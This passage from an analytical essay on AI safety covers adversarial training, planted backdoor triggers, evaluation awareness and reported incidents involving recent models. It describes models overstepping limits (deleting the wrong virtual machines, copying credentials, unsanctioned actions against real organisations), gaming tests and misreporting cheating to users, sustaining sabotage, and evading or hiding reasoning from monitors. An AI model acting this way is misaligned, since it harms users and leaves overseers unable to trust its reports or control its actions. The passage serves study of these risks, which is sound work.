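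The overseer also relies on help from the model under inspection, and that help may be worthless if the model is already deceptive. Developers could instead use an older version that they trust, but the newer model might be able to fool it.

One reason to expect the inspection to be manageable is that training only improves the parts of a network that do something during training. A model that competently pursues the wrong goal must therefore be using abilities that were active in training, so Christiano hoped that inspectors could look for the problem there, without analysing every situation the model might meet.

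Five of the 11 proposals that Hubinger reviewed in 2020 include relaxed adversarial training. He thought inspecting a finished model could plausibly reveal a slightly wrong goal, but was unlikely to expose a model that was actively hiding its goal. He therefore wanted inspection to happen during training, to stop deception from developing.

A model trained to pass an inspection of its internals may learn to make them look safe, leaving only the failures that the inspectors can't detect. Proponents can reply that the inspection has to work only until the point when the model would otherwise have become deceptive, and that nothing is trying to evade it before then. This reply is reasonable if the inspection starts early enough and has small blind spots, but both conditions are hard to check.

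None of the self-play systems described earlier has an overseer of this kind, since their attackers write real prompts and their referees read real answers. The closest commercial equivalent is probably a safeguard described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). While GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra writes an answer, classifiers monitor its internal activity for signs of harmful content and can pause the answer for a further check. Detecting that a model is about to write something dangerous is much easier than predicting what it would do in a situation it has never encountered.

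### A planted behaviour that survived

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known experiment on hidden triggers, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour more effectively.

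Adversarial training can leave a failure in place when the attacker doesn't know what triggers it. Suppose a model always misbehaves when it sees the trigger, and also misbehaves by mistake on 5% of prompts that merely resemble it. The attacker finds some of these lookalikes, and training penalises the model for misbehaving on them. The failure rate on the attacker's prompts then falls from 5% to zero, which looks like a complete success to the developers, but the model still misbehaves whenever it sees the real trigger.

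The main objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour. Their experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a hidden trigger, or that a trigger which arose by accident would be as precise or as hard to remove, which is a good reason not to treat it as a forecast. But it does show that in adversarial training, an attacker can stop finding failures while the trigger still works.

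Later tests have looked for deception that nobody planted. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming by AI systems, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The survey reports that after the model had acted deceptively, it sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. The deception persisted within a conversation, which is little evidence of whether it would survive further training.

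In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research. OpenAI reports that AISI confirmed no cases when Sol started a task from the beginning. When AISI started it partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, Sol continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, the same rate as GPT-5.5. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning but didn't disclose it to the user. The low rates are some evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage, but only if Sol didn't detect that it was being watched.

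### Recognising a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI saw this in 3.2% of the sabotage tests that started from the beginning and 9% of those that started partway through. Apollo saw it in 16% of Sol's samples in its own tests for deception and sabotage, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that Sol recognises tests less often, or that it recognises them just as often without writing so.

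OpenAI measured a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. On OpenAI's alignment tests, Sol did this slightly more than GPT-5.5 when both used the same amount of reasoning. Metagaming was especially common when the model faced impossible coding tasks.

A model can recognise that it is being tested without knowing how to pass. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability), Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

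An AI system can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is a test. OpenAI (2026) describes an exercise at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities. Irregular told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently because it mistook it for part of the simulation.

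One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary work. OpenAI takes records of real use, cuts them off partway and has the new model continue them. For coding tasks, another model simulates the software tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real record out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Metagaming was extremely rare in these simulations.

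This makes it harder for a model to behave well only in tests. But the simulations repeat ordinary work, so they will rarely include a trigger that is rare in that work. An attacker can use adversarial prompts to create unusual situations, but the more unusual a situation is, the easier it may be for the model to recognise as a test.

### GPT-5.6 Sol without an attacker

GPT-5.6 Sol trained on GPT-Red's attacks and resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it cheated on tasks when nobody was attacking it. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave Sol a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected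 answer.

The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

OpenAI found similar behaviour when Sol was used inside the company. In one case, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, it searched hidden files for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running. In simulations of OpenAI's internal coding work, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although the rate was still low. OpenAI suspects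 this is partly because Sol is more persistent, and says that such models tend to assume an action is allowed unless it is clearly forbidden.

The most serious incident happened at AISI in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, including an attempt to use fake identities to get malicious code into a public software project.

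The other two came from one of 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Sol used an access token that another company's model had left publicly accessible, tried to get around account limits, and registered accounts with outside services. It also connected a server containing attack code to the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and AISI found no harm from any of the 19 actions. One run in 35 is too little data to estimate a rate, since the 95% interval extends from below 0.1% to about 15%.

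None of this contradicts OpenAI's claims about prompt injection. In GPT-Red's game, a defender that ignored the injection but used someone else's credentials to finish the user's task would apparently have won the round, unless a separate check caught it.

We also can't tell from the reports whether training on GPT-Red's attacks made such behaviour more or less common, because OpenAI has published no results for a version of Sol without that training. Sol was not worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on every measure. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. The case does show that a model can resist injections very well and still overstep its instructions when nobody has tried to mislead it.

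Much of the model's bad behaviour happened in tests, where testers could see it, so this isn't a case of a model that behaves well only in tests. METR finds this reassuring, because if OpenAI notices and reports these faults, it would probably notice more dangerous ones too. But METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change any conclusions.

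### Giving the attacker new goals

Supporters of self-play can reply that nothing restricts the attacker to injections. Once OpenAI knew to look for self-replication, it made that one of GPT-Red's goals, and it could do the same for overstepping. The attacker might set up a task that can't be done honestly, leave a password where the defender will find it, and win if the defender uses it. In its post on GPT-Red, OpenAI says today's models can help make future ones more aligned as well as more robust.

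Such a game would probably reduce the behaviour that METR and AISI saw. Attackers should find examples easily, because difficult tasks seem to provoke it. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed to the incident, though some models also broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

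But developers have to think of a goal before they can reward an attacker for reaching it. AISI hadn't told the models not to deceive real people, because it hadn't seemed necessary. A list of goals drawn up before July 2026 might well have left out getting a model to deceive real people too.

The referee would also have a harder job than in a game about injections, because whether a model has overstepped depends on what the user would have allowed, and the model may hide what it did. AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. In some cases Sol took steps to avoid the checks it expected. In its private reasoning, it often described its approach as cheating, which it then played down in its report to the user. In separate tests, AISI found that monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning.

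If the referee reads the defender's reasoning, the defender's reward depends on how that reasoning looks, and it can get more reward by leaving out incriminating thoughts. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the reasoning for this reason. Developers must therefore choose between using the reasoning to train the model and keeping it as an independent check. The check is still worth protecting because models aren't yet good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. When OpenAI told Sol to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in its reasoning, Sol succeeded in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.4%.

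Even if the attacker had many more goals, training could correct a failure only after the attacker created the situation and the defender misbehaved in it. The attacker still could not write the factors of RSA-2048, so finding a trigger like that would depend on interpretability tools that can read it from the model.
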